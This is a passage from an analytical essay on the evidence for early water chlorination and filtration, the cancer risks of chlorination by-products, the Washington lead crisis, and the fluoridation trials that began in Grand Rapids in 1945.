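*The role of public health improvements in health advances*, by the economists Cutler and Miller (2005), is the best-known attempt to measure the benefit. They followed 13 large cities from 1900 to 1936, when the overall death rate fell by 30 per cent. The cities introduced filters and chlorine in different years, and Cutler and Miller argued that this timing was close to accidental. They therefore compared each city's death rate after it cleaned its water with its own earlier trend and with the rates in other cities in the same year. They also adjusted for differences in age, sex, race and birthplace.

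Cutler and Miller concluded that clean water explained 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality and 74 per cent of the fall in infant mortality. These figures were partly the result of an arithmetical error. Their regression measured changes in the logarithm of the death rate, and a change of −0.13 in the logarithm is a fall of 12.2 per cent, not 13. Their *Erratum* revised the shares to 41 per cent for total mortality and 59 per cent for infant mortality.

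These shares are surprisingly large given how few people died of typhoid. In 1900 typhoid killed about 46 of every 100,000 people a year in these cities, out of 1,935 deaths from all causes. By 1936 the typhoid rate was close to 1 and the rate from all causes was 1,354. The fall in typhoid therefore accounts for less than 8 per cent of the total fall. For clean water to account for 41 per cent, it must also have prevented many deaths from other diseases, and Cutler and Miller's estimates do include pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria. An infection from dirty water might weaken people who then die of something else. But a link between clean water and diphtheria could equally mean that cities were improving in other ways when they installed filters.

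Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, extended the comparison to 25 cities and to 1940. They also included sewage treatment and clean-milk rules, so that their effects would not be credited to water treatment. Filters were associated with 11 to 12 per cent fewer infant deaths. None of the other measures, including chlorination, appeared to have contributed.

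They also found out why their results differed from the earlier ones. *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), a rejoinder by the same three economists, reports that 79 of Cutler and Miller's 410 infant death counts were wrong. Correcting them reduced the estimated effect of filters on infant deaths from 35 per cent to 12 per cent.

The two sides disagree more about total deaths, because of the population figures. A death rate is deaths divided by population, and nobody counted the population between censuses. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used official rates, which the Census Bureau had calculated by assuming that each city kept growing as it had in the previous decade. From 1918, they drew a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. Detroit grew much faster than the Bureau assumed. Its official 1917 rate of 1,894 deaths per 100,000 implies slightly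 over 600,000 residents, but the straight line gives more than 800,000, which lowers the rate to 1,405. Switching methods in 1918 therefore creates a large false drop in Detroit's death rate and a false rise in Jersey City's.

Cutler and Miller (2020) replied in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, accepting that they had made mistakes and that the effect on infants was markedly smaller. They put clean water's share of the fall in total mortality at 38 per cent and kept that figure in the published version (Cutler and Miller, 2022). They defended their population figures by arguing that neither method is ideal, since the real population didn't grow in a straight line. The table converts the main estimates into percentages.

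| Analysis | Filters: fall in all deaths | Filters: fall in infant deaths | Chlorine without filters: fall in all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller, original | 15% | 35% | 2% |
| Cutler and Miller, errors corrected | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| The same, with one method for population | 8% | 12% | 4% |
| Anderson and colleagues, 25 cities | 1–2% | 11–12% | None found |

The two sides now nearly agree on infant deaths. Anderson and colleagues have the better case on total deaths, because a method that changes in the middle of the period can produce false drops like Detroit's. Using one method throughout reduces clean water's share from 38 per cent to roughly a quarter, even if all of Cutler and Miller's other choices were right. Those choices also affect the estimate, which fell by more than half when Anderson and colleagues removed the allowance for each city's own long-run trend from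 the original analysis.

Cutler and Miller showed that their result holds despite disagreement over when each city began treatment. They tried all 8,192 combinations of the two sides' dates, and every estimate stayed within their original margin of error. But that margin was wide, from a fall of about 3 per cent to one of about 21 per cent, so the test was easy to pass.

The table's last column is the most relevant to Jersey City, and none of its figures for chlorine is statistically distinguishable from zero. That includes the figures from Cutler and Miller, the study people usually cite for the benefits of clean water. Nearly all the benefit they found came from filters, which Jersey City's supply did not have.

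That doesn't show chlorine was useless. Typhoid caused about 2.4 per cent of deaths in 1900, and the standard error on the corrected estimate for chlorine is also about 2.4 per cent. If chlorine had eliminated typhoid and done nothing else, the effect on total deaths could easily have gone undetected. The estimate for typhoid deaths alone is hardly more precise. Cutler and Miller's figures suggest that chlorine without filters reduced them by about 10 per cent, but are compatible with anything from a 34 per cent fall to a 23 per cent rise.

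An average over a whole city can also hide a benefit to some of its residents. *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary by Anderson, Charles and Rees for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a further study covering 1906 to 1938. Chlorination had no visible effect on deaths among White infants, but it was associated with a 9 per cent fall in deaths among Black infants and a 17 per cent fall in deaths from diarrhoea among Black children under two. Black families may have been less able to afford to boil their water, or their children may have been more vulnerable because they were more poorly nourished. This is the best statistical evidence here that chlorine saved lives, and it suggests that those least able to protect themselves gained most.

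### Why the city records are hard to read

People at the time mostly compared deaths before and after a city acted. Johnson's USGS paper gives typhoid death rates for nine cities that installed filters. The rate fell by 62 to 81 per cent in all nine, and in Albany it went from 90 per 100,000 to 21. Later studies confirm that filters reduced typhoid, but without figures for cities that made no change, nobody can tell how much of each fall would have happened anyway.

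Adding comparison cities helps only if they did different things at different times. Suppose a city filters its water in 1909, adds chlorine in 1910 and sets standards for milk in 1911. If deaths are lower in 1912, researchers can't tell from its records how much each step contributed. To separate the effects, they need cities that took the steps in a different order or years apart, and a sample of 13 or even 25 cities includes few of these. Chlorination also spread so quickly that by 1914 untreated cities were becoming scarce.

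Some measures also protect against the same germs. Chlorine has few germs left to kill in well-filtered water, and a household that already boils its water gains nothing from either filtration or chlorination. The effect of chlorine therefore depended on what else a city and its residents were doing. In Cutler and Miller's estimates, filtration and chlorination together did less than the sum of their separate effects.

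Even the starting date can require judgement. Philadelphia opened its filter plants one by one between 1902 and 1909, with the largest last. Anderson and colleagues dated filtration there to 1906, while Cutler and Miller first used 1908 and later preferred 1909. The estimated effect of filters was either 9 or 14 per cent, depending on whether a city was counted as treated for part of a year or all of it.

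Starting treatment during an outbreak would add another bias, since outbreaks usually subside anyway. People also blamed water for some diseases that had other sources. NBER describes a study in which filters reduced deaths from diarrhoea among small children by 15 per cent in the cooler months, but had little visible effect from June to September, when most of those deaths occurred. The summer deaths probably came from spoiled food or contact between people, so better refrigeration may have done more to prevent them.

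### What the evidence of 1908 justified

Leal and the court had good reason to conclude that bleach killed sewage bacteria in this water, that the dose was far too small to poison anyone quickly, and that the company could stop at any time. They also knew that typhoid spread through water and killed people every year. This was enough evidence to start treatment and watch the results closely, but not to call the treatment entirely harmless or treat it as a complete replacement for sewers. Leal went further still when he called the treated water "the safest water in the world" in testimony quoted in *How One Man Poisoned a City's Water Supply*.

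The case for speed was also weaker in Jersey City than in many other places. Its reservoir was clean for most of the year, so bleach could prevent only the illness caused by a few periods of contamination. The city had asked for sewers, which would have kept much of the filth out without adding anything to the water. But sewers would have been slow. The city was still seeking state approval for a trunk sewer in February 1918, and without bleach its residents would have drunk untreated water during every period of contamination until then. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the company could have told people what it was adding without delaying the plant.

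Typhoid was common, and cities recorded the deaths it caused. A large city of 250,000 people with the average typhoid death rate of 1900 would have had about 115 typhoid deaths a year. If a new treatment halved them, the drop would show in the death register within a few years, although its cause would still be hard to establish. Operators also had daily bacterial counts, which were an imperfect guide, as Fuller found, but measured germs that were actually in the water.

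A defence against an engineered pandemic offers no such feedback. If the chance of a human-caused outbreak is 0.3 per cent a year, within the range that forecasters' estimates support, a city that ran lamps or vapour for ten years would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no outbreak. Its records would then look the same whether or not the equipment could have stopped the pathogen, while any harm from daily exposure would accumulate. The closest equivalent to Jersey City's typhoid is ordinary respiratory infection. Influenza and colds are common, and researchers can count cases in treated and untreated buildings. A defence that reduced them would have a measurable benefit now, even if the pandemic never came.

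## Chlorination by-products: harms found in the 1970s

Jersey City's lawyers told a court that nobody could know the long-term effects of drinking chlorinated water. In 1974, 66 years after the city began chlorinating its supply, chemists in the Netherlands and the United States showed that chlorine forms chloroform in drinking water. Chloroform causes cancer in rats and mice. In many studies, people whose water contains more chloroform and related chemicals get bladder cancer somewhat more often, but researchers still disagree about whether the chemicals cause it.

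### How treated water comes to contain chloroform

According to *Chemistry and Toxicity of Disinfection*, most of the carbon in typical rivers and lakes is in humic materials, which come mainly from decaying plants. Chlorine reacts with these materials as well as with microbes. The products include trihalomethanes, small molecules in which one carbon atom holds one hydrogen atom and three atoms of chlorine, bromine or, more rarely, iodine. Chloroform is the trihalomethane with three chlorine atoms. The reaction doesn't depend on industrial pollution, so it can happen even in water from a clean lake.

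*Treatment Techniques for Controlling Trihalomethanes in Drinking Water* (Symons, Stevens and colleagues, 1981), an EPA guide, explains what affects the amount of trihalomethanes in tap water. The reaction that forms them may finish within an hour or continue for several days, so they can go on forming in the pipes between the treatment plant and the tap. Warmth speeds up the reaction. Bromide, which occurs naturally in many waters, changes the mixture. In one laboratory test, 23 times as much chlorine as bromine was available to react, yet the trihalomethanes that formed contained more than twice as much bromine as chlorine. Two cities that use the same dose of chlorine can therefore have quite different trihalomethanes in their tap water.

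Trihalomethanes are only part of that mixture. *Chlorination disinfection by-products, public health risk tradeoffs* (2009) counts more than 600 by-products reported in drinking water. Most studies of human health use total trihalomethanes as a marker for all of them because utilities measure trihalomethanes routinely. If some other by-product causes cancer, studies could still find a link with trihalomethanes, but it would be less clear.

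### Why nobody found them before 1974

Trihalomethanes evaporate easily and usually occur in tap water at up to tens of micrograms per litre (µg/L), or parts per billion, so older tests for organic matter usually missed them. In a standard American test, chemists passed water through carbon, washed the carbon with chloroform, evaporated the chloroform and weighed what remained, so the test could not detect chloroform that was already in the water.

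Gas chromatography, which chemists developed in the 1950s, made the search possible. A stream of gas carries the vaporised sample through a long column, and different compounds take different times to reach a detector at the end. In one method that EPA later approved, the chemist first bubbles an inert gas through the water to drive out the volatile compounds, catches them on an absorbent material, then heats it to release them into the column.

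A few earlier reports had mentioned chloroform in treated water. In 1974 Rook in the Netherlands, and Bellar, Lichtenberg and Kroner at EPA, showed that chlorination was producing it. EPA surveyed 80 American water utilities in early 1975 and found at least four trihalomethanes at every one that used free chlorine. Symons and colleagues concluded that the reaction must have been happening for as long as cities had chlorinated their water.

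### Animal tests and the problem of dose

In 1945, researchers reported liver tumours in mice fed chloroform, but nobody then knew that millions of people were drinking small amounts of it. The US National Cancer Institute published a larger test in March 1976, in which its staff gave rats and mice chloroform in corn oil five days a week for 78 weeks. At the higher of two doses, 24 per cent of the male rats developed kidney tumours and more than 90 per cent of the mice developed liver cancer. Such tumours were rare or absent in untreated animals.

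Symons and colleagues report tumours at chloroform doses of 100 to 133 milligrams per kilogram, and none at 17 milligrams per kilogram in three experiments. An adult weighing 70 kilograms who drinks two litres a day of water containing 100 µg/L of chloroform takes in about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram, roughly 35,000 times less than the lowest dose at which they report tumours. Any estimate of the human risk therefore depends on what scientists assume about doses far below those they tested.

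The US National Academy of Sciences and an EPA group estimated that drinking water containing chlorination by-products for 70 years would cause three or four extra cancers per 10,000 people. Health Canada used data on kidney tumours in rats and judged the lifetime risk at 100 µg/L negligible, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*.

### Bladder cancer in people

The first human studies compared whole districts. *Epidemiological approaches in the investigation of environmental causes of cancer* describes one in which cancer deaths were higher in areas that took their water from the Mississippi. Deaths were also higher in more urban areas, where people may have smoked more and done more industrial work. By 1979 EPA had 18 studies of cancer and drinking water. It considered them too weak to establish a link but strong enough to keep the possibility open.

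Later researchers mostly used case-control studies. They recruited people with bladder cancer and similar people without it, asked where each had lived, and estimated decades of exposure from water records. In 2004 Cristina Villanueva and colleagues pooled six such studies with more than 8,000 participants. Men whose water had averaged more than 1 µg/L of trihalomethanes had a 24 per cent higher risk of bladder cancer than men with less exposure. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* translates this into about seven extra cases per 1,000 people over a lifetime, roughly 20 times the American estimate from the 1970s for water at 100 µg/L. Either the effects of chloroform in rodents poorly predict those of the whole mixture in people, or the human studies overestimate the risk.

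| Analysis | Groups compared | Relative risk of bladder cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Villanueva and colleagues, 2004 | Men above 1 µg/L, against lower exposure | 1.24 |
| Costet and colleagues, 2011 | Men above 50 µg/L, against below 5 | 1.51 (1.26–1.82) |
| Helte, Säve-Söderbergh and colleagues (2022), in *Chlorination by-products in drinking water and risk of bladder cancer* | 15 µg/L or more, against none | 0.90 (0.73–1.11) |
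| *Exposure to Drinking Water Trihalomethanes and Risk of Cancer* (2025) | Highest exposure, against lowest | 1.33 (1.04–1.71) |

The Swedish study by Helte and colleagues is the main reason for doubt. They followed 58,672 people for 16 years and estimated exposure from water records rather than patients' memories. Of these people, 831 developed bladder cancer, and the risk did not increase with exposure. But few Swedes drink water with very high concentrations of by-products. If the risk rises by 0.4 per cent for each microgram per litre, as the case-control studies suggest, it would be only 8 per cent higher at 20 µg/L than with no exposure, which is within the study's margin of error. The study is good evidence against a large effect at ordinary European concentrations, but it can't exclude a small one.

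*Exposure to Drinking Water Trihalomethanes and Risk of Cancer* is a meta-analysis of research published up to April 2024. It found a statistically significant increase in bladder cancer risk only at trihalomethane concentrations above 41 µg/L, which is well below the American and European limits. It also found a 15 per cent higher risk of colorectal cancer in the most exposed group. It rates the evidence for both cancers as "limited-suggestive". *Bladder cancer risk factors*, a review of meta-analyses, places the evidence on by-products and bladder cancer in its lowest quality category.

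### How many cases, if the link is causal

Evlampidou, Font-Ribera and colleagues (2020), in *Trihalomethanes in Drinking Water and Bladder Cancer Burden in the European Union*, gathered measurements from 26 of the 28 countries then in the EU. The population-weighted average was 11.7 µg/L, and national averages ranged from almost nothing in Denmark to 66 µg/L in Cyprus.

The figure of 0.4 per cent per microgram came from pooled data on 9,458 people. At T micrograms per litre, the odds of bladder cancer are multiplied by 1.004 to the power T, which is 1.048 at 11.7 micrograms per litre. The share of cases due to the exposure is (1.048 − 1) ÷ 1.048, or 4.6 per cent. The same calculation for each country gave a total of 6,561 cases a year (95 per cent interval 3,389 to 9,537), or 4.9 per cent of bladder cancers in adults.

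Evlampidou and colleagues assumed that the chemicals cause cancer, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line but not about whether they do. Some of the exposure data were also poor. The estimate of 1,047 cases in Romania, for example, is based on measurements covering 7.4 per cent of its population. If the chemicals have no effect at low concentrations, the total would be much smaller, because several large countries have averages below 12 µg/L.

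American estimates are higher. *Risk Factors Associated with Urothelial Bladder Cancer* cites 8,000 out of 79,000 cases a year. *Analysis of Cumulative Cancer Risk Associated with Disinfection Byproducts* attributes about 400,000 lifetime cases to the large water systems that draw on rivers and lakes, or roughly 5,700 a year if a lifetime is 70 years. The American and European estimates all start from similar studies of people and assume that the link is causal, so they don't independently confirm each other.

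### Why causation is still open

The link has some biological support, because several by-products damage DNA in laboratory tests. Evlampidou and colleagues describe an experiment in which 49 adults swam for 40 minutes in a chlorinated pool. Swimmers with more brominated trihalomethanes in their breath afterwards also had more signs of genetic damage in their blood and urine. However, signs of damage after one swim do not show that a tumour will develop.

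There are reasons to doubt that the by-products cause bladder cancer. Most of the case-control studies found no increase in risk among women, or even a decrease, and nobody has a good explanation. It is also unknown which by-product would be responsible. Smoking is a major cause of bladder cancer, so a small error in adjusting for it could produce a false link of this size.

The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classes chloroform as a possible human carcinogen. In 2024 its advisers gave by-products in water high priority for a first evaluation (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024, *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs*). The schedule IARC (2026) published in July runs to October 2027 and includes no meeting on them.

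Researchers continue to find possible new harms. *Community Water Trihalomethanes and Chronic Kidney Disease* links brominated trihalomethanes to kidney disease in a study that followed 89,320 women who worked in Californian schools. *Drinking Water Contaminant Exposures and Risk of Uterine Cancer* reports a similar link for uterine cancer among 53,100 female educators in the same state. Researchers who examine many diseases will find some links by chance, so both results need repeating elsewhere.

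The evidence best supports a small increase in bladder cancer at high concentrations of by-products, which is plausible but unproven. At Europe's average concentration, the increase is mostly an extrapolation. In 1998, *Safe drinking water* suggested that by-products might be the most important environmental carcinogens, measured by the number of cancers they cause each year. Later research has not supported that, but it hasn't shown that by-products are harmless either.

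### Limits that kept disinfection going

In November 1979, five years after the discovery, EPA set a limit without waiting for proof of harm. It capped the yearly average for four trihalomethanes combined at 100 µg/L. Systems serving more than 75,000 people had two years to comply, and those serving 10,000 to 75,000 had four. EPA left the decision for the smallest systems to each state. The rule also required utilities to get approval before significantly changing their treatment, so that they wouldn't meet the limit by letting microbes through. The American Water Works Association, which represents the industry, challenged the rule in court two months later.

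In 1998 EPA lowered the limit to 80 µg/L, added a limit of 60 µg/L for five haloacetic acids (another group of by-products), and extended the rules to small systems. In 2006 it kept those limits but required each sampling site to meet them. Until then a utility could average its results across a city, so homes at the far end of the pipes might have received water well over the limit. Schoeny (2010), in *Disinfection By-products*, describes the task as balancing the risks from microbes against the risks from chemicals.

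To comply, utilities could remove humic matter with filters or activated carbon before adding chlorine, which also reduces the amount of chlorine the water needs. They could add the chlorine later in the process, blow air through the finished water to drive off the trihalomethanes, or switch to another disinfectant. Symons and colleagues judged that any of these could work without more bacteria reaching the tap, provided operators disinfected properly and monitored the result closely.

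The other disinfectants also have drawbacks. Ozone leaves no disinfectant in the water to protect it on the way to the tap, and it can turn bromide into bromate, which regulators also limit. Chlorine dioxide produces chlorite. Chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, forms few trihalomethanes but kills microbes less effectively. By 1981 EPA's researchers knew that every replacement produced by-products, some with unknown health effects.

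### Peru and Washington

Cholera reached Peru in January 1991. By the end of September the country had reported 270,000 cases and 2,577 deaths. A story spread that Peruvian officials had stopped chlorinating water because they feared by-products. An article reposted by Pool Solutions quotes the journal *Nature* calling it a "sobering case of risk assessment gone wrong".

*The 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru* (2005) rejects this account. Drawing on investigations in the cities of Iquitos and Trujillo and interviews with leading Peruvian disease researchers, it found no evidence that anyone had decided to stop chlorinating because of by-products. There was little chlorination outside the capital, sewage was getting into drinking water, and the treatment and distribution systems were inadequate. The rebuttal is more convincing than the original story because it uses local evidence. It acknowledges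 that people in Peru had raised concerns about by-products, and argues that these distracted from bigger obstacles to expanding chlorination. Field investigators linked cholera to drinking unboiled, unchlorinated water, so the epidemic is still a fair example of the harm untreated water can do.

The harm in Washington, DC, is much better established. In November 2000 the plant supplying the city switched from free chlorine to chloramine to meet the new by-product limits. Many homes had lead service pipes, and free chlorine had maintained a crust inside them of lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, so the crust changed into forms of lead that dissolve more easily.

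In 2003, tests of some 6,000 homes found that about two-thirds had water with lead above 15 µg/L, the level at which US rules call for action. Most residents learned of the problem from a newspaper in January 2004. The engineer Marc Edwards and colleagues later found that high blood lead had become more than four times as common among children up to about 15 months old. In 2004 the plant began adding orthophosphate, which forms a protective coating inside pipes, and lead levels fell.

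Other American cities had used chloramine for decades. Their experience was evidence about the disinfectant, but nobody could predict from it what would happen in Washington's lead pipes. Testing tap water for lead during a trial on a few streets with these pipes would probably have revealed the problem within months.

### Cancers caused against typhoid prevented

How would the cancers compare with the deaths that chlorine prevented? A rough estimate can set typhoid as it was in large American cities in 1900, when it killed about 46 people per 100,000 a year, against bladder cancer. It needs several assumptions:

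- By-products cause all of the extra bladder cancer that the case-control studies associate with them, and the risk rises by 0.4 per cent per microgram at every concentration.
- Bladder cancer is as common as it was among adults in the European Union in 2016, at about 33 cases per 100,000 a year, and a quarter of patients die of it.
- Everyone has an adult's risk and has drunk the water long enough for the full effect to appear.
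- By-products cause no other disease, and chlorine prevents no infection except typhoid.

At Europe's recent average level, 6,561 cases among 405 million adults is 1.6 cases and 0.4 deaths per 100,000 adults. At 100 µg/L, the risk is 1.49 times the risk without exposure, which adds about 15.6 cases and 3.9 deaths per 100,000.

| Effect | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| By-products at 11.7 µg/L | 0.4 caused |
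| By-products at 100 µg/L | 3.9 caused |
| Chlorine, if it cuts typhoid deaths by 10% | 4.6 prevented |
| Chlorine, if it cuts typhoid deaths by half | 23 prevented |

With by-products at Europe's present level, chlorine would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced typhoid deaths by just 1 per cent. With by-products at 100 µg/L, the reduction would have to be 8.5 per cent. Cutler and Miller's very uncertain estimate for chlorine without filters was about 10 per cent. If that is right, chlorine in an uncontrolled supply would prevent only slightly more deaths than it caused.

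Several of the assumptions make chlorine look worse than it was. In 1908 many people died before reaching the ages at which bladder cancer is common, while typhoid killed many children and young adults, so each typhoid death cost more years of life. Chlorine also kills the germs that cause cholera and some other intestinal diseases. But if by-products also cause colorectal cancer, which is much more common than bladder cancer, the number of cancer deaths attributed to them could more than double.

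The estimate doesn't apply to a modern city with good sewers and filters, because typhoid there would not return to its 1900 level if chlorination stopped. An international assessment that GreenFacts reproduces calls the risks from by-products "extremely small" compared with those of inadequate disinfection, but water can be safe without chlorine. Denmark relies on clean groundwater and mostly uses no disinfectant, and the Netherlands uses ozone and ultraviolet light.

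### What waiting in 1908 would have revealed

If Jersey City and every other city had refused to chlorinate water until someone knew the long-term effects, researchers would have had no exposed people to study. The by-products form only when people chlorinate water, and any cancers would appear only after people had drunk it for many years. The case-control studies that Evlampidou and colleagues used covered the previous 40 years of exposure.

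A controlled comparison would have been better than waiting, but in 1908 it would have had little chance of detecting the harm. Researchers comparing two equal groups would need about 390 cases of bladder cancer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 33 per cent increase. At today's rates, that means about a million person-years, such as 50,000 people followed for 20 years, after the exposed group had already drunk chlorinated water for decades. Detecting the 5 per cent increase estimated for Europe's average exposure would take more than 14,000 cases and over 40 million person-years. In 1908 America had no cancer registries covering whole populations, and cigarette smoking, which causes bladder cancer, was about to become far more common.

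Chemists couldn't have found the hazard either, because they had no way to measure traces of chloroform. Testing the water on animals would not have helped, because it contained thousands of times too little chloroform to cause a detectable number of tumours in a few hundred rats.

Even if chlorine prevented only a tenth of typhoid deaths, a city of 250,000 people that delayed chlorination would have had 11 or 12 more deaths a year, at the death rate of 1900, until filters, sewers or better hygiene arrived. Waiting for the discovery of 1974 would have meant at most 66 such years, and the city still wouldn't have fully known whether the by-products were safe.

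The later part of the delay was avoidable. Sensitive gas chromatographs existed by the end of the 1950s, so chemists could have looked for volatile by-products perhaps 15 years earlier than they did. Cities could also have reduced the hazard without knowing about it by filtering their water before chlorinating it, because filters remove some of the humic matter along with the germs. Chemists today are better placed with far-UVC lamps, because they already know that the lamps produce ozone and can measure it in a room before anyone moves in.

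## Fluoridation: unfinished trials and a lasting dispute

On 25 January 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city in the world to add fluoride to its drinking water to reduce tooth decay. The scientists in charge planned to compare it for 15 years with a similar city nearby that would go without the treatment. Jersey City had no such comparison in 1908. But the US Public Health Service endorsed fluoridation after five years, and the comparison city began adding fluoride in the seventh year. Americans still argue about fluoridation, now mostly over whether it slightly lowers children's intelligence.

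### What people knew before the trial

Research on fluoride began with the damage it does to teeth. According to Distillations' *Pipe Dreams* (2011), a dentist in Colorado Springs, Frederick McKay, found brown stains on the teeth of 80 per cent of the town's schoolchildren. He suspected the water, and by 1928 he had noticed that stained teeth had fewer cavities. In 1931 a chemist at the aluminium company Alcoa identified fluoride, which occurs naturally in some water, as the cause of the staining, now called dental fluorosis.

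H. Trendley Dean of the Public Health Service then surveyed towns across the country. He tentatively settled on 1 part per million (1 milligram per litre, or mg/L) as the concentration that protected teeth well without much staining. When a biochemist proposed adding fluoride to water with less than this, Dean was horrified and persuaded his colleagues to run a long comparison first. CDC's *Timeline for Community Water Fluoridation* records that in December 1944 the American Dental Association's journal withdrew some of its earlier criticism of the idea but still called for more research before anyone adopted it.

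These scientists had a large advantage over the engineers who introduced chlorine, because some people already drank water that naturally contained fluoride. In Aurora, Illinois, the water contained 1.2 mg/L, and reliable records showed that the level had been constant since 1895, so many residents had drunk it all their lives. An obvious illness caused by that dose would probably have been noticed, but a subtle one might have been missed because nobody had looked for it systematically.

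### How the trials worked

Four cities in the United States and Canada took part in the trials, each paired with a similar city that had little fluoride in its water. Grand Rapids was paired with Muskegon, Newburgh in New York with Kingston, Evanston with Oak Park, and Brantford in Ontario with Sarnia. CDC gives the planned length as 15 years. Other accounts give ten, including a historical marker in Grand Rapids quoted by WGVU (2024). According to the marker, organisers chose the city for its many schoolchildren and its closeness to Muskegon and to Lake Michigan, which has little natural fluoride.

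*Effect of Fluoridated Public Water Supplies On Dental Caries Prevalence* (Arnold, Dean and Knutson, 1953) describes the trial's method. Dentists first examined virtually every schoolchild in both cities. Each autumn they returned to 25 Grand Rapids schools that reflected the city's social mix, and to nearly all the schools in Muskegon. They counted permanent teeth that were decayed, missing or filled. The analysis left out children who had lived elsewhere for more than three months in any year. The examiners didn't know which children these were, but they did know which city they were working in.

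This could have influenced their judgement of a doubtful spot on a tooth, but it could hardly have influenced the count of missing teeth. That count fell among Grand Rapids children up to age 13 and did not fall in the same way in Muskegon. The table shows the average number of decayed, missing or filled permanent teeth per child.

| Age | Grand Rapids, 1944–45 | Grand Rapids, 1951 | Muskegon, 1944–45 | Muskegon, 1951 | Aurora, 1945–46 |
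|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 3.90 | 2.04 | 3.81 | 3.52 | 1.52 |
| 13 | 9.73 | 6.60 | 9.98 | 9.36 | 3.09 |
| 16 | 13.50 | 11.06 | 14.07 | 13.16 | 5.19 |

Among nine-year-olds, decay fell by 48 per cent in Grand Rapids and 8 per cent in Muskegon. The youngest children benefited most. In 1951 only the six-year-olds and some of the seven-year-olds in Grand Rapids had been born after fluoridation began, and the six-year-olds had about as little decay as those in Aurora.

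Although dentists examined tens of thousands of children, the trial compared only two cities. If diet or dental care had improved in Grand Rapids but not in Muskegon, the resulting drop in decay would have looked like a benefit of fluoride, however many children took part. Arnold and colleagues knew of no other special dental programme in either city. Smart Cities Dive reports that a comparison of fluoridated Newburgh with Kingston found 58 per cent less decay among Newburgh's children after ten years. An unrelated change is unlikely to have favoured the fluoridated city both times.

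The trials produced much less evidence about safety. Arnold and colleagues report that after seven years there were "no established complaints of any ill effects" from residents or manufacturers. But complaints are a poor guide to harm. People in Grand Rapids complained of sore gums and peeling enamel weeks before fluoridation started, because newspapers had wrongly announced an earlier date. And no one would complain of a small loss of intelligence, because no parent could notice it. Doctors in Newburgh and Kingston did examine children's growth and bones over ten years and found no important difference, but they were checking physical health rather than intelligence.

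### The endorsement and the loss of Muskegon

The Public Health Service and the American Dental Association endorsed fluoridation in 1950 under pressure from John Frisch of Wisconsin's dental society and Frank Bull of the state's health board, who found the early results compelling. New York's health department also endorsed fluoridation midway through its own trial. The number of Americans drinking fluoridated water rose from 5 million in 1951 to 41 million by 1960.

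In 1950 the oldest children born in Grand Rapids since fluoridation began were five, and the first permanent teeth usually appear at about six. The trial therefore couldn't yet show how fluoride from birth would affect permanent teeth. Supporters of endorsement relied on its results in older children, who had started fluoride late, and on the much lower decay in towns like Aurora. This evidence gave them good reason to expect a benefit, and the 1951 figures supported that expectation, but it gave them much weaker grounds for declaring that a lifetime's exposure had no other effects.

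Muskegon's officials saw the results in Grand Rapids, 40 miles away, demanded fluoride for their own city and began adding it in July 1951. *Grand Rapids Fluoridation Trial* (2022), by the New York State Coalition Opposed to Fluoridation, argues that this "scientifically nullified the study", and that decay had by then fallen in both cities. The second claim is misleading. Between the first examinations and those of 1950, decay among six-year-olds fell by 66 per cent in Grand Rapids and 8 per cent in Muskegon. Among nine-year-olds it fell by 39 per cent in Grand Rapids and rose by 2 per cent in Muskegon. By the time the comparison ended, it had shown that fluoride reduced decay in children.

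After losing Muskegon as a comparison, the Grand Rapids study could no longer show how large the benefit would become or whether anything else would happen later. When the study finished in 1959, examiners found 55.5 per cent less decay per child, but they could compare this only with the city's own past. Decay among Muskegon's 11-year-olds had fallen by 15.5 per cent by 1951, though fluoride had contributed almost nothing. Arnold and colleagues thought such changes might partly reflect sampling error. Without Muskegon, nobody could tell how much of the later fall in Grand Rapids would have occurred anyway. Kingston remained untreated, so the loss of comparison cities was less complete than opponents suggest.

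Keeping Muskegon as the control would have meant more tooth decay there. By 1951, decay among nine-year-olds had fallen by about 1.6 more teeth per child in Grand Rapids than in Muskegon. If each of the roughly 8,300 young people whom dentists first examined in Muskegon had lost that benefit, they would have had about 13,000 more damaged teeth, with a lot of pain and dental bills. But dentists could repair most of the damage, individual families could have obtained fluoride in other ways, and the trial's results would have applied to a country of 150 million people.

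### How much decay fluoridation prevents now

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled the research on fluoridation in 2015. It estimated that starting fluoridation reduced the number of decayed, missing or filled teeth by 35 per cent in baby teeth and 26 per cent in permanent teeth. But most of the studies were done before 1975, when fluoride toothpaste was less common and children had far more decay to prevent.

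The 2024 Cochrane update separated older studies from those done after 1975. In the older studies, fluoridation prevented about 2.1 damaged baby teeth per child. In the newer ones, it prevented 0.24, or about one tooth for every four children, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.52 fewer damaged teeth to 0.03 more. The newer estimate came from only two studies with 2,908 children, so it is quite possible that the true benefit is somewhat larger, or nil.

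Fluoride toothpaste is the most likely reason for the fall in fluoridation's benefit. Distillations reports that researchers now attribute fluoride's benefit to contact with the teeth, not to swallowing it. Fluoridated water also touches the teeth, but it adds less protection for a child who already brushes with fluoride toothpaste twice a day. Fluoridation could therefore have worked very well in 1951 and help only slightly now, even if there was no mistake in the original trial.

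Evidence on what happens after fluoridation stops is mixed. Calgary, in Canada, stopped in 2011 and resumed in 2025. Seven years after it stopped, 64.8 per cent of its seven-year-olds had decay in their baby teeth, against 55.1 per cent in Edmonton, which still fluoridated. This study again compared one city with another, although researchers had also examined children in both cities before the full effects of stopping could appear. In the Finnish town of Kuopio, which stopped in 1992, decay did not increase over the next six years. Finnish children had easy access to public dental care, so they may have depended less on fluoridated water.

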